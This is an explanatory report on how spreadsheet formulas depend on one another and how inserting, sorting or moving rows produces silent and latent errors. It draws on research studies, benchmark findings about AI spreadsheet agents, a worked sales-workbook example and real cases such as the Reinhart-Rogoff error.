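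Much of what researchers know about dependencies comes from two collections of real workbooks. EUSES contains about 4,500, most of them found on the web, and dates from 2005. The Enron collection contains more than 15,000 workbooks attached to the emails of Enron, an American energy company. The emails became public during the investigation that followed its bankruptcy. Jansen (2015), in *Enron versus EUSES*, compared the two:

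| Measure | Enron | EUSES |
|---|---|---|
| Workbooks with links between sheets | 20% | 10% |
| Workbooks with links to other files | 11% | 1% |
| Longest chain of precedents behind a formula, median | 1 step | 1 step |
| Longest chain of precedents behind a formula, maximum | 1,205 steps | 273 steps |
| Direct and indirect precedents of a formula, median | 3 cells | 4 cells |
| Direct and indirect precedents of a formula, maximum | 22,702 cells | 6,536 cells |

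The figures for chains and precedents leave out formulas that only copy another cell, such as =A1. Most formulas are simple. The profit formula in the sales workbook, with 11 precedents and a chain of four steps, is more complicated than the typical formula in either collection. Jansen concluded that large, highly connected workbooks exist in business but are not very common.

Long chains are less rare when counted by workbook. *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails* (Hermans and Murphy-Hill, 2014) found at least one chain of five or more steps in 22% of the Enron workbooks that had formulas. It also found that an average of 9.6 other formulas depended on each formula that displayed an error such as #REF!. A silent error can spread through the same links, but researchers can't search for it the same way because it looks like an ordinary value.

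Tang and colleagues studied only large workbooks, from Enron and from GitHub, a website where people share code and files. In these workbooks, as many as 300,000 cells could depend on a single cell, and a chain of dependencies could be 200,000 steps long.

These studies don't show how many cells a typical edit affects. Jansen counted the cells behind each formula, but the effect of an edit depends on how many formulas use the edited cell. A workbook with 5,000 orders might multiply each order's quantity by the same price. Each formula would have only two precedents, but a new price would change 5,000 results. Tang and colleagues counted dependents, but they reported the most connected cell in each file and left out small files.

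A 2012 study by Hermans and colleagues gives better evidence that people don't know the links in their own workbooks. The researchers asked ten employees of Robeco each for a large, complex workbook they often used, then showed them a diagram of the links between its sheets. All ten were surprised. One asked, "are you sure that arrow is correct?" In the most extreme case, 220 formulas on ten sheets depended on a single sheet. The owner realised that anyone who changed that sheet would have to check the other ten. The sample was small, came from one company and included only complex files, but these were experienced users looking at their own work.

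### Whether software can find an edit's reach

A program can trace thousands of cell references because they are stored in the file. Tang and colleagues compressed these links and found all the dependents of a cell in 167 milliseconds or less, even in their hardest tests. Without compression, the slowest search took almost 49 seconds.

AI systems can use this information too. Microsoft's Excel agent starts with a summary of the workbook that includes its formula dependencies. *SheetCompass* (2026) describes an agent with tools for searching a graph of the workbook and finding the cells connected to a given cell. Such an agent could list the three cells that depend on the price before changing anything, so the user would not have to trace them by hand.

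Software can find every cell that depends on a given cell through ordinary references within one workbook, but an agent has to look for those dependents and use what it finds. *SheetAlign* (2026) describes a system that gives the AI model only the parts of the workbook that seem relevant to the task, such as the target cell, nearby values and related formulas. This helps the model write a formula but could leave out a dependent on a distant sheet. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) found that AI models had moderate success editing individual cells but struggled to keep connected cells consistent.

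Dependencies are harder for software to trace when a formula uses INDIRECT or OFFSET. A program can calculate the workbook and record which cells these functions use, but they may use different cells after the next edit. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) found a similar problem with AI agents. Retinraj tracked which facts the agents read when they made decisions, so that they would know which decisions to revisit if a fact changed. This reduced the work to review but could miss alternatives that the agents had not looked at the first time.

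Software that can only see the sales workbook also can't find a budget workbook that uses its figures. It would have to search every file that might contain a link, including copies on other people's computers.

Sometimes the graph contains too many links. The formula with the most direct precedents in the Enron spreadsheets was a VLOOKUP that referred to 13,057 cells. It searched for a label in the first column of a large table and returned a value from the third. Only 103 of those cells could affect the answer, but a simple list of precedents would include all 13,057.

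At other times a link is missing. *MBABench* (2026) found that some spreadsheet agents tended to type numbers where they should have written formulas. The numbers were usually correct. But if an agent types 14,000 as the revenue, the dependency graph will correctly show no link between revenue and price, and nothing in it will show that there should be one.

A reviewer can't tell from a list of changed cells, even a complete one, whether the changes are right. Typing a price of 220 instead of 22 changes the same three cells. Even the intended price of 22 raises cost to 9,240, because the workbook calculates cost as 60% of revenue. That makes sense if the cost is mainly sales commission, which rises with the price. But if the business buys each product for 12, cost should stay at 8,400, and profit should be 7,000 instead of 6,160. Excel recalculates every cell correctly whether the cost is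 commission or purchases, so the reviewer has to know what the business pays for.

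## References that change when rows are inserted, sorted or moved

Raising the price in the sales workbook changes one number and no formulas. Adding a region inserts a row that pushes down the cells below it, so the spreadsheet program has to rewrite the formulas that refer to those cells. If it rewrites them in a way the user didn't expect, or if the software making the edit doesn't rewrite them at all, the workbook usually shows a wrong number that looks ordinary.

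### What the dollar sign controls

When someone copies a formula, its relative references change, while its absolute references, written with dollar signs as in $B$4, stay the same. A mixed reference fixes only the column or only the row. Microsoft's *Switch between relative, absolute, and mixed references* shows what happens to each type when someone copies a formula two cells down and two to the right:

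| Reference | Type | In the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Relative | C3 |
| $A$1 | Absolute | $A$1 |
| A$1 | Mixed, row fixed | C$1 |
| $A1 | Mixed, column fixed | $A3 |

Moving a formula has a different effect from copying it. According to Microsoft's *Move or copy a formula in Excel*, cutting and pasting a formula leaves its references unchanged, whatever their type. Moving the profit formula from Summary!B4 to Summary!D4 leaves it as =B2-B3. Copying it there changes it to =D2-D3, which subtracts one empty cell from another and shows 0.

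A dollar sign in a cell reference only matters when someone copies the formula, but some people expect it to lock the reference in place. When someone inserts or deletes rows, Excel updates E$4 and E4 in the same way. Wyatt, in *Adding Rows without Changing a Cell Reference*, describes a user who had the formula =SUM(E$4:E76) under a column of data and expected the dollar sign to hold the range at row 4. When the user inserted a row at row 4, Excel changed the formula to =SUM(E$5:E77), which left out the new row.

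People usually want Excel to update references when cells move. If someone adds a title row at the top of the Inputs sheet, the price moves from B2 to B3, and Excel changes Inputs!$B$2 to Inputs!$B$3 in every formula that uses it. If the dollar signs kept the reference fixed at B2, the revenue formula would no longer use the price.

### Reference instability

A reference sometimes follows the data and sometimes keeps pointing to the original cells. If someone drags the fourth region's 110 units from Sales!B5 to Sales!D5, the formula =Sales!B5 becomes =Sales!D5 and still shows 110. But the formula for the total is still =SUM(B2:B7), and B5 is now empty, so the total falls from 700 to 590.

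Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Kale*, call this problem reference instability: what a formula refers to can change when someone inserts, sorts or moves rows, columns or cells. They describe five risks to a workbook that was correct before the edit:

- Someone inserts a row or column next to a range, and the range doesn't include it.
- Someone sorts a table, and a formula elsewhere now refers to a different item.
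- Someone moves a row at the end of a range, and the range stretches or shrinks.
- Someone sorts a table that contains a named cell, and the name stays behind.
- Someone copies a formula whose references are relative when they should be absolute.

The last of these is the copying mistake that made revenue 0 in the second year of sales. Dollar signs prevent it, but not the other four.

### Inserting a seventh region

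The business expands to a seventh region and sells 80 units there. Total units should rise to 780, revenue to 15,600, cost to 9,360 and profit to 6,240. The figures in the workbook depend on where the new row goes and which software inserts it. In every case below, the total moves from Sales!B8 to Sales!B9.

| Software and position of the new row | Total formula | Total shown | Cell used for revenue | Revenue shown |
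|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet program, between two regions | =SUM(B2:B8) | 780 | Sales!B9 | 15,600 |
| Spreadsheet program, above the first region | =SUM(B3:B8) | 700 | Sales!B9 | 14,000 |
| Spreadsheet program, below the last region, range not extended | =SUM(B2:B7) | 700 | Sales!B9 | 14,000 |
| File library that leaves formulas alone, below the last region | =SUM(B2:B7) | 700 | Sales!B8 | 1,600 |
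| File library that leaves formulas alone, between two regions | =SUM(B2:B7) | 630 | Sales!B8 | 3,000 |

Only the first row of the table is correct, and none of the other results is an error value such as #REF!. The mistake is especially easy to miss when revenue shows as 14,000, because people saw that same figure before the edit.

The natural place for the new region is row 8, just below the other six. Excel sometimes extends a total automatically to include a row inserted there, although Coblenz and colleagues write that Excel, Google Sheets and Apple's Numbers don't. Jelen (2018), in *Problem With Two AutoSum*, shows Excel doing this when the range already covers at least three cells, the setting "Extend data range formats and formulas" is on, and someone types a number in the new row. Microsoft's *Advanced options* describes that setting as copying formats and repeated formulas to new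 rows, and doesn't mention totals. The Sales sheet has six regions, so a user who types 80 in B8 with the setting on should get the correct revenue of 15,600.

However, one blank cell can stop Excel from extending the range. Suppose the seventh region's figure is late, so the user inserts its row but leaves B8 empty, then inserts an eighth region with 60 units as row 9. The total, now in B10, is still =SUM(B2:B7). In Jelen's test, filling in the blank later did not restart the updating, so revenue would stay at 14,000 when the correct figure with both regions is 16,800. Jelen tested only typed entries, so an agent that writes the number through a programming interface should check the range rather than rely on Excel to extend it.

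When Excel leaves the range too short, it may put a small triangle in the corner of the total's cell. According to Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel*, the program marks a formula if there are filled cells between it and the range it refers to. Users can switch this rule off, or choose Ignore Error for a single cell, which keeps the mark from returning there in later checks.

The triangle doesn't always appear. Hurst (2025), in *Excel, what's occurrin' 3*, an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, describes a firm that goes from two partners to four. Each partner's share of the profit is 21, but the total comes to 42 rather than 84 because it still covers only two rows. Hurst found that Excel marked an incomplete total when the omitted cell held a typed number but not when it held a formula. Even when the triangle appears, it is on the Sales sheet, so someone who reads only the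 Summary sheet sees revenue of 14,000 and no mark.

LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, lets users choose whether a range expands when someone inserts a row or column next to it. According to LibreOffice's *General*, the option works only if the range already spans at least two cells in that direction. In *calc settings should be more user friendly*, a discussion on the program's bug list, a developer opposed turning the option on by default because it affects every edge of a range and every formula that refers to the range.

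A sales workbook might have two formulas that add the sales of six regions in B2:B7. One gives the total, and the other is for comparison with last year, when the business had six regions. When a seventh region is added, the total should include it and the comparison should not. Both formulas contain B2:B7, so a program can't tell from the ranges which one to extend.

A workbook's author can reduce the risk in advance:

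- Jelen leaves a thin grey row between the data and the total and includes it in the range. A region inserted above the grey row is then inside the range.
- Wyatt suggests starting the range at the heading, because SUM ignores text. With =SUM(B1:B7), a row inserted above the first region is also inside the range.
- Hurst recommends Excel tables, which are lists that Excel treats as a unit. A total that refers to a table column should include new rows at the bottom, whether they contain numbers or formulas.

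### Inserting the row with code

Excel updates references, within the limits just described, when an agent works through Excel, but they may not be updated at all when an agent edits the saved file with code. The openpyxl documentation page *Inserting and deleting rows and columns, moving ranges of cells* states that this Python library "does not manage dependencies, such as formulae, tables, charts" when code inserts or deletes rows, so whoever writes the code has to update them.

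In the sales workbook, the command to insert a row at row 8 moves the total down to B9 but changes no formulas. The code then writes 80 in the new row. Summary!B2 still contains =Sales!B8\*Inputs!B2, but Sales!B8 now holds the seventh region's figure. When Excel next calculates the workbook, revenue is 80 × 20 = 1,600, cost is 960 and profit is 640.

A business used to revenue of 14,000 would probably notice 1,600, but other results of the same fault are much harder to notice. If the code had inserted the region between the third and fourth regions, the formula =Sales!B7 would show the fifth region's 130 units instead of the sixth region's 150.

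Deleting a row can fail more visibly. If code deletes row 7, which holds the sixth region, the total moves up to B7 but its formula is still =SUM(B2:B7). The formula now includes its own cell, which Excel normally reports as a circular reference.

Similarly, when openpyxl moves cells, it leaves their formulas unchanged by default. It has an option to adjust them, but even then it doesn't update defined names or formulas in other cells that refer to the moved ones.

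Code can still insert the seventh region correctly, but it has to change the total to =SUM(B2:B8) and the revenue formula to =Sales!B9\*Inputs!B2, then look on every sheet for other formulas, names and charts that refer to row 8 or below. Jelen's grey row would correct the total to 780, but the revenue formula would refer to the grey row and show 0.

*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in code that an AI model wrote to delete every column whose heading contained a certain word. The code checked the columns from left to right and deleted each match immediately. If columns C and D both match, deleting C moves D into its place, and the code goes on to the new column D without checking the one that moved. As a remedy, the researchers gave the model ready-made spreadsheet tools, including one that deletes the chosen columns in a single operation and one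 that fills a formula down a range and adjusts its relative references.

Their model was small, and they describe the problem as one that affects small and medium-sized models. A stronger model may well write the code correctly, but the tools are still useful because they work out the new positions for the model. Incorrect references are also one of the ten kinds of error that AI systems have to find and repair in *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

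### Sorting, moving and naming

In the original workbook, North is in row 4 with 90 units. The Summary sheet shows North's sales using the formula =Sales!B4. Someone then sorts the regions by units, largest first. North moves to row 7, but the formula still refers to B4, which now holds another region's 120 units. The total is still 700, so checking it would not reveal the error.

If the user had cut North's row and pasted it elsewhere, the formula would still have referred to it. *The Exception that Improves the Rule* (2016) describes this inconsistency in commercial spreadsheets, which treat references as tied to particular cells when a row is moved but as relative positions when rows are sorted.

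Naming the cell does not prevent this error. If Sales!B4 is named NorthUnits, the name moves with the cell when someone cuts and pastes it, but stays at B4 when someone sorts the table. After the sort, =NorthUnits on the Summary sheet shows 120. The error is harder to spot than with =Sales!B4 because the name appears to describe the value.

Sorting can also damage formulas inside the table. Say column C shows each region's revenue, and C7 contains =B7\*Inputs!$B$2, which is 150 × 20 = 3,000. The same sort moves that region to row 2, and Excel changes the formula to =B2\*Inputs!$B$2, so the result is still 3,000. But if the author wrote =Sales!B7\*Inputs!$B$2, naming the sheet the formula is already on, Excel doesn't adjust the reference. The formula still refers to B7, which now holds North's 90 units, so it shows 1,800.

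Better Solutions' *Bug* demonstrates this fault and points out that people can end up with such references without realising. A user reported the same fault in 2018 in *Sort function introduces errors*, a thread on a Microsoft forum. In Better Solutions' example, the sort changed the grand total. In the sales workbook, if every formula in column C named its sheet, the total would stay at 14,000, but most of the six revenues would be next to the wrong region.

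Moving the first or last row of a range can change which cells a formula includes. With the regions in their original order, =SUM(Sales!B2:B4) adds the three regions that one manager runs and gives 310. If someone moves row 4 to just below row 6, the end of the range moves with it. The formula becomes =SUM(Sales!B2:B6) and gives 550, because it now includes two regions that another manager runs.

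### What people expect to happen

Coblenz and colleagues first asked five graduate students to predict what a spreadsheet would do. Four of the five got at least three of the four questions about copying and dollar signs right. They did worse on three questions about inserted rows, with 7 correct answers out of 15:

| Where the new row goes | Correct answers | What happens to the range |
|---|---|---|
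| Directly above the range | 0 of 5 | It moves down and leaves out the new row |
| In the middle of the range | 3 of 5 | It grows to include the new row |
| Directly below the range | 4 of 5 | It stays the same and leaves out the new row |

Five people are too few to estimate how common these misunderstandings are. The scoring of the last question is also debatable, because the person marked wrong expected the range to include the new row, which Excel would have done under the conditions Jelen describes. Still, none of the students knew what happens to a row inserted above a range, even though they came from fields such as computer science and business analytics.

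### Kale and the comparison with Google Sheets

The same researchers built Kale, a prototype spreadsheet program that prevents many of these errors by restricting what a formula can refer to. Each sheet is a table with a named heading for every column. A formula can refer to one cell, a whole column or a whole row, but not to a range such as B2:B7. The formula for total units would be =SUM(Units), which includes a new region's row wherever someone inserts it.

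Kale also redefines absolute and relative references so that they determine which cell a formula refers to after the sheet is restructured. Units[0] is absolute and refers to the first row below the heading. If a sort moves that row, the reference follows it, because Kale finds each row by a permanent ID. Units[+1] is relative and always refers to the cell one row below the formula, whatever that cell contains. Names move with their cells during a sort.

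The researchers then gave 25 people, aged 18 to 27, up to an hour to complete four tasks based on real workbooks. Twelve used Google Sheets and 13 used Kale, after watching a six-minute tutorial. Both groups rated their spreadsheet experience at about 5.4 on a scale of 1 to 10. Participants could search the web but not use generative AI. Each task involved sharing the workbook with a fictional colleague, which gave people a reason to get the formulas right, but the researchers did not tell them to double-check.

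The table shows how many people finished with an error caused by each risk. It leaves out unfinished tasks and people whose other mistakes kept them from encountering the risk.

| Task and risk | Google Sheets | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| Class list: rows added at both ends of a range | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 13 |
| Gradebook: column added next to a range covering part of a row | 10 of 12 (83%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
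| Gradebook: rows added below a range | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 13 |
| Gradebook: sorting changes what a formula refers to | 5 of 9 (56%) | 0 of 12 |
| Gradebook: names stay behind after sorting | 7 of 9 (78%) | 0 of 13 |
| Pay table: moving rows at the ends of a range | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Fish forecast: relative references in copied formulas | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

Many Google Sheets users didn't notice that a formula had gone wrong, and some who did notice didn't fully repair it. In the class list, four people corrected only one end of a range when both ends needed extending. None of the seven people whose names stayed behind fixed the error. Two others avoided it by typing the scores into the formula instead of using the names. The researchers counted this as avoiding the risk, although the typed values would be wrong as soon as a score changed.

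Kale did not remove the risk in the second row of the table. A gradebook formula averaged each student's project scores, which shared a row with test scores. When participants added a column for a new project, the average left it out. Kale's whole-row references would have included the test scores, so the Kale formula listed the project cells one by one. Of the 13 people using it, 11 did not add the new cell.

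Kale also caused an error of its own in the pay table. The task was to swap the pay in two rows. Two people swapped the job titles and then moved the rows, and Kale's references followed the rows to their new positions. The average pay therefore stayed the same, but it should have changed because the formula was meant to use whatever pay now belonged to those jobs.

The improvements in the other four gradebook and class-list results were statistically significant even with so few people, but the difference in overall correctness, which also counted other kinds of mistakes, was not. The researchers designed the tasks to trigger these risks, so an error rate of 83% doesn't mean that 83% of column insertions in ordinary work cause errors. Most participants were also young and had moderate experience, and none chose to use Excel, whose warning triangle might have helped with some of the insertions.

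### What is lost without ranges

To test whether ordinary workbooks can do without ranges, the researchers translated 60 workbooks from the EUSES collection by hand into Kale, which forbids ranges. Fifty of the workbooks contained ranges, and the other ten contained only references to single cells. All 60 could be translated, in 4 to 44 minutes each, with an average of 18.

This shows that people who know Kale well can usually find another way to write a formula, but not that an accountant would want to. The researchers did not translate functions that Kale lacks, and they left out workbooks with links between sheets. By their count, these made up 3% of the collection; Jansen's count was higher. They would have left out the sales workbook too, because its revenue formula uses two other sheets.

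Users also lose some freedom in how they lay out a sheet. The Google Sheets version of the fish forecast had the number of fish to add each month in a small separate table, but in Kale it had to go in extra columns of the main table. A subtotal for three of the six regions would have to list three cells, and someone would have to remember to add a fourth. Coblenz and colleagues have proposed queries as a remedy, so that a formula could average only the salaries of people with more than ten years' experience, but they did not test them.

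Users can get some of the benefit without a ban. In the study, one Google Sheets user working on the class list and two working on the gradebook avoided insertion errors by referring to a whole column, such as A:A. Excel tables protect totals in a similar way and still let users write ordinary ranges elsewhere. The study compared Kale only with Google Sheets, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement a business could get by putting its sales list in an Excel table.

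## Errors that look like correct results

When a seventh region is added at the edge of a formula's range, the formula can leave it out and show total revenue as 14,000 instead of 15,600. The wrong total looks like a correct one, though some other spreadsheet errors are easier to see.

### Silent, visible and latent errors

A **visible error** is a fault that the program marks. If someone deletes the Inputs sheet, the revenue, cost and profit cells all show #REF!, so nobody will mistake them for correct results.

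A **silent error** is a wrong value that appears with no mark or warning. If the formula for total units is =SUM(B3:B7), it leaves out the first region, and revenue shows as 12,000 instead of 14,000. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) similarly distinguishes errors that the application identifies from errors that a developer or user has to find.

A **latent error** is a fault that gives the right value now and a wrong one after a later change. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) takes the term from the psychologist James Reason. Panko calls errors that make a final value wrong quantitative and all others, including latent errors, qualitative. *In Search of a Taxonomy for Classifying Qualitative Spreadsheet Errors* (2011) argues that reviewers should record latent errors before a workbook goes into use, even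 if every number in it is correct.

A latent error can become a silent one without anyone changing the faulty cell. Both kinds can go unnoticed for years. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) describes a mistake in a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh that lasted eight years before anyone saw its effects. The ventilation then needed £16 million of work. The paper compares the mistake to a dormant software bug, but if the specification was wrong throughout, it was a silent error under the definitions used here.

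Panko points out that calling something an error requires an external standard, such as a definitive test or general agreement. Suppose the business divides a rent of 1,200 among its six regions. An equal split charges each region 200, while a split by units sold charges the largest region 257. Accountants could argue for either method, and no invoice or bank record would show which is right, so the difference is a disputed modelling choice rather than an error.

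A formula is wrong if it doesn't do what the workbook's author says it does. For example, if a column is headed "Rent, by units sold" but its formula divides by six, the formula is wrong because it doesn't match the heading.

### What keeps an error silent

An error usually stays silent because of three conditions:

- **The formula is valid.** Excel can calculate =SUM(B3:B7) as easily as =SUM(B2:B7). It may mark a range that stops next to a filled cell, but it has no way of knowing which regions the author meant to include.
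- **The result has a plausible size.** Revenue of 12,000 could be the result of a slow month.
- **Nobody compares the result with anything independent.** If customers paid 14,000 into the bank, a glance at the bank statement would expose the mistake. Another formula that uses the same faulty total would not.

People sometimes notice an error because of its size. In 2026, a shifted row in an Excel file caused Sutter County, California, to receive about $105 million for education instead of its proper share of $25 million. According to Thorne and Collins, the county noticed the excess and returned it. An extra $1 million might well have looked normal.

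Even a large error can go unnoticed if nobody checks. The cryptocurrency company Crypto.com mistakenly transferred A$10.5 million to a customer and did not notice for seven months. Thorne and Collins blame the lack of any comparison between the payment and the intended refund.

These examples come from a collection of 121 publicly reported spreadsheet incidents between 1995 and 2026. Formula mistakes, wrong entries and mistakes in moving data account for 71 of them. The collection can't show how common silent errors are, because it contains only those that somebody eventually noticed and reported.

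### The main kinds of silent error

The table gives an example of each kind, mostly from the sales workbook.

| Kind of error | Formula or entry | What the cell shows | What it should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range that omits a row | Total units: =SUM(B3:B7) | 600 | 700 |
| Hardcoded value | Revenue: =700\*Inputs!B2 | 14,000 | 14,000, until the units change |
| Wrong sign | Profit: =B2+B3 | 22,400 | 5,600 |
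| Wrong unit | Price: 20, in euros, in a workbook that uses dollars | 20 | 22, if a euro is worth $1.10 |
| Double counting | Revenue: =SUM(Sales!B2:B8)\*Inputs!B2 | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| Approximate-match lookup | Price of product 104: =VLOOKUP(104,A2:B4,2) | 20, the price of product 103 | #N/A, because product 104 isn't in the list |
| Automatic conversion | Product code: 3-4 | A date in March or April | 3-4 |
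| IFERROR hiding a fault | North's units: =IFERROR(VLOOKUP("North",Sales!A2:B7,2,FALSE),0) | 0, after someone renames the region | 90 |

**Signs and units.** A missing minus sign changes a result by twice the amount involved. Thorne and Collins recount that in 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss. The error changed the estimated payout to investors by about $2.6 billion, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had promised. In the sales workbook, a profit of 22,400 on revenue of 14,000 is impossible. But if the business records a 50 refund as a sale, revenue is only 100 too high, and few people would notice.

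Unit mistakes are hardest to see when they are small. A price typed in cents instead of dollars makes revenue 100 times too large, which is easy to notice, but a price in euros could make revenue 14,000 instead of 15,400, which looks plausible.

The formula in the table double-counts every unit because it adds the six regions' figures and their total. The error is easier to miss when the range includes only a subtotal for one or two small regions.

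**Approximate-match lookups.** VLOOKUP accepts an approximate match unless its fourth argument is FALSE or 0. If a list contains products 101, 103 and 105, with prices of 18, 20 and 25, a search for product 104 finds the largest code that isn't above 104, which is 103, and returns 20. This is right for a table of discounts, where an order of 700 units should get the rate that starts at 500, but for product codes it returns the price of a different product. If the list isn't sorted, an approximate match can return the wrong row even for a code that is in the list.

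Excel can store a number as text, often after someone imports or pastes data. If the fourth region's 110 units are text, =SUM(B2:B7) ignores them and gives 590. The formula =B2+B3+B4+B5+B6+B7 converts the text back to a number and gives 700. Excel may mark the text cell with a small triangle, but it doesn't mark the total.

Spreadsheet programs can also turn codes into dates. *Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use* describes a survey in Türkiye about drugs that reduce stomach acid. The researchers recorded multiple answers as codes separated by full stops, so "1.3.4" meant answers 1, 3 and 4. The spreadsheet program changed that entry to 1 March 2004. It converted 11 cells like this, affecting 10 people's answers. The researchers worked out the original codes from the dates and confirmed all 11 against the paper questionnaires, an independent record that most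 spreadsheets lack.

Spreadsheet programs can also mishandle long identification numbers. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* warns that these programs can round specimen barcodes or display them in scientific notation. Excel keeps only 15 digits of a number, so if it treats a 16-digit barcode ending in 7 as a number, the last digit becomes 0.

**IFERROR** replaces any error value with something the author chooses. Someone might notice a 0 beside North and investigate. But if another formula adds that 0 to the other five regions, the total is 610 instead of 700, and 610 looks normal. Without IFERROR, North's cell and the total would both have shown #N/A.

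Replacing an error value is sometimes right. A profit margin for a month with no revenue shows #DIV/0!, and under the grading criteria of *MBABench*, a workbook should handle such cases. The formula =IF(B2=0,"No sales",B4/B2) displays a label instead of a made-up number, and other errors still appear.

### How a hardcoded value goes wrong

The revenue formula in the sales workbook is =Sales!B8\*Inputs!B2. If someone replaces the reference to Sales!B8 with 700, the number that cell currently displays, the formula becomes =700\*Inputs!B2 and revenue is still 14,000. This is a latent error, because every value in the workbook is still correct.

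A month later, a colleague finds that the first region sold 200 units, not 100, and corrects Sales!B2:

| Result | Before the correction | What it should be afterwards | What the workbook shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total units | 700 | 800 | 800 |
| Revenue | 14,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 |
| Cost | 8,400 | 9,600 | 8,400 |
| Profit | 5,600 | 6,400 | 5,600 |

The colleague made a correct edit and saw the total on the Sales sheet change as expected. The three wrong values are on another sheet, and they are wrong because they did not change, so someone who checks only the cells that changed won't find them.

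Changing the price won't reveal the fault either, because the formula fails only when the number of units changes. Before the correction, raising the price to 22 still gives the correct revenue of 15,400.

According to Panko, the most common qualitative error is hardcoding, or typing a number into a formula instead of a cell reference. Panko also cites a 1997 experiment by Teo and Tan in which students who hardcoded numbers made more mistakes when they later changed the assumptions. Thorne and Collins report that a hardcoding error in an actuary's spreadsheet led a South African pension fund to overpay departing members for several years.

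Some numbers can safely be typed into a formula, such as the 12 that converts a monthly fee to a yearly one. But the number of units sold needs its own cell because the business expects to correct it.

### Two hard cases from MBABench

*MBABench* tests AI systems on building complete financial workbooks. An AI judge grades the formulas and layout as well as the numbers. In two workbooks built by the web version of Claude, the judge failed numbers that were correct.

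One task was to calculate a company's earnings over the last twelve months, updated each quarter, by adding four quarters. The window in Claude's formula was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were close together, so the answer happened to match the expected one.

If a formula that sums four quarters of earnings is off by one quarter, its total changes only by the difference between the quarter it wrongly includes and the one it leaves out. Suppose five quarters of earnings are 50, 48, 52, 51 and 50. The last four add up to 201, and so do the first four, so a formula that sums the first four by mistake still gives the right total. If the company later corrects the fifth quarter to 60, the right total becomes 211, but the formula still gives 201.

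Under the definitions above, this is a latent error. The definitions classify a fault by its effect on the values rather than by how bad the formula is, so the term may sound too mild for a formula that adds the wrong quarters. That effect can be a matter of luck, and the same formula would have been a silent error if the company's earnings had been growing. A check that compares only final numbers would have passed this workbook.

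The other task was a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows. Claude calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in as values, so those columns had no formulas to check. The numbers were correct, but the judge said that pasting in values "completely obscures the logic and makes the model unauditable".

Whether pasted values are an error depends on what the workbook is for. If it records a simulation that has already run, fixed values are appropriate, and formulas might be a risk because a later edit could change the record. But this task called for a working model that other people could follow and revise, so the pasted columns are a latent error. If someone changes an assumption, the pasted results stay the same, and any that should have changed are now wrong.

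### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing rows

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on government debt and economic growth. They grouped 20 advanced economies by the size of their debt each year from 1946 to 2009. They reported that growth averaged −0.1% when public debt was above 90% of GDP (a country's annual economic output), and between 2.8% and 4.1% in the groups with less debt.

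In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin report that they could not reproduce these results from the data Reinhart and Rogoff had put online. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the original spreadsheet. Its formulas averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

An averaging formula in the spreadsheet for "Growth in a Time of Debt" mistakenly left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Only Belgium's omission affected the high-debt group, because Austria and Denmark had no years of such high debt and the paper had already excluded those years for Australia and Canada. The average of the remaining countries looked ordinary, and outsiders didn't see the formula for nearly three years.

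Herndon and colleagues also objected to two features of the calculation. It left out several early post-war years for three countries, and it gave each country equal weight, so one year of −7.6% growth in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in the UK. The table shows how each feature affected average growth in the high-debt group.

| What the calculation includes | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All the data, with every year counted equally | 2.2% |
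| Missing rows only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, and a copying mistake in New Zealand's figure | −0.1% |

The missing rows lowered the average by 0.3 percentage points, both on their own and when combined with the other two problems. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) accepted the mistake and gave the same figure. Correcting only the range would have given growth of 0.3% in the high-debt group and 2.5% in the next group down, so the steep drop that made the paper famous would have remained.

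The range was clearly an error, since nobody defended leaving out five countries in alphabetical order. The weighting was a disputed choice. Herndon and colleagues called it inappropriate, but they acknowledged that 19 years in one country might not deserve 19 times the weight of one year elsewhere, because a country's growth in one year is related to its growth in the next. In their published response, Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the calculation error but defended their research.

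The missing years are harder to classify. Herndon and colleagues called them a selective exclusion. Reinhart and Rogoff described adding New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949 as a "coding correction", because a summary table that came with the spreadsheet already listed those years as included. If so, the spreadsheet didn't do what they said it did, and the omission was also an error, and a more important one. Their final average for the high-debt group was 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which New Zealand growth figures they used.

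"Growth in a Time of Debt" was influential enough that a 2013 budget plan passed by the US House of Representatives cited it as the only evidence about high debt and growth. That influence came from the paper's whole result, and the missing spreadsheet rows explain only 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the published growth figure and the critics' figure. The citation also doesn't show that politicians would have chosen differently without the paper. These are reasons to doubt the common claim that the spreadsheet error caused the spending cuts that governments made after the 2008 financial crisis.

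### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The office that made the trades, known as the "London Whale" trades, had recently adopted a new model of Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period in all but the worst cases. The trade publication CFO reports that the bank ran the calculations on spreadsheets and that an internal review found the process "error prone".

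According to Thorne and Collins, one formula divided by a sum when it should have divided by an average. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so this halves the result. For example, if a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average of the two gives 9.5%, while dividing by their sum gives 4.8%. Both are plausible changes in a rate. The mistake made the portfolio look less risky than it was.

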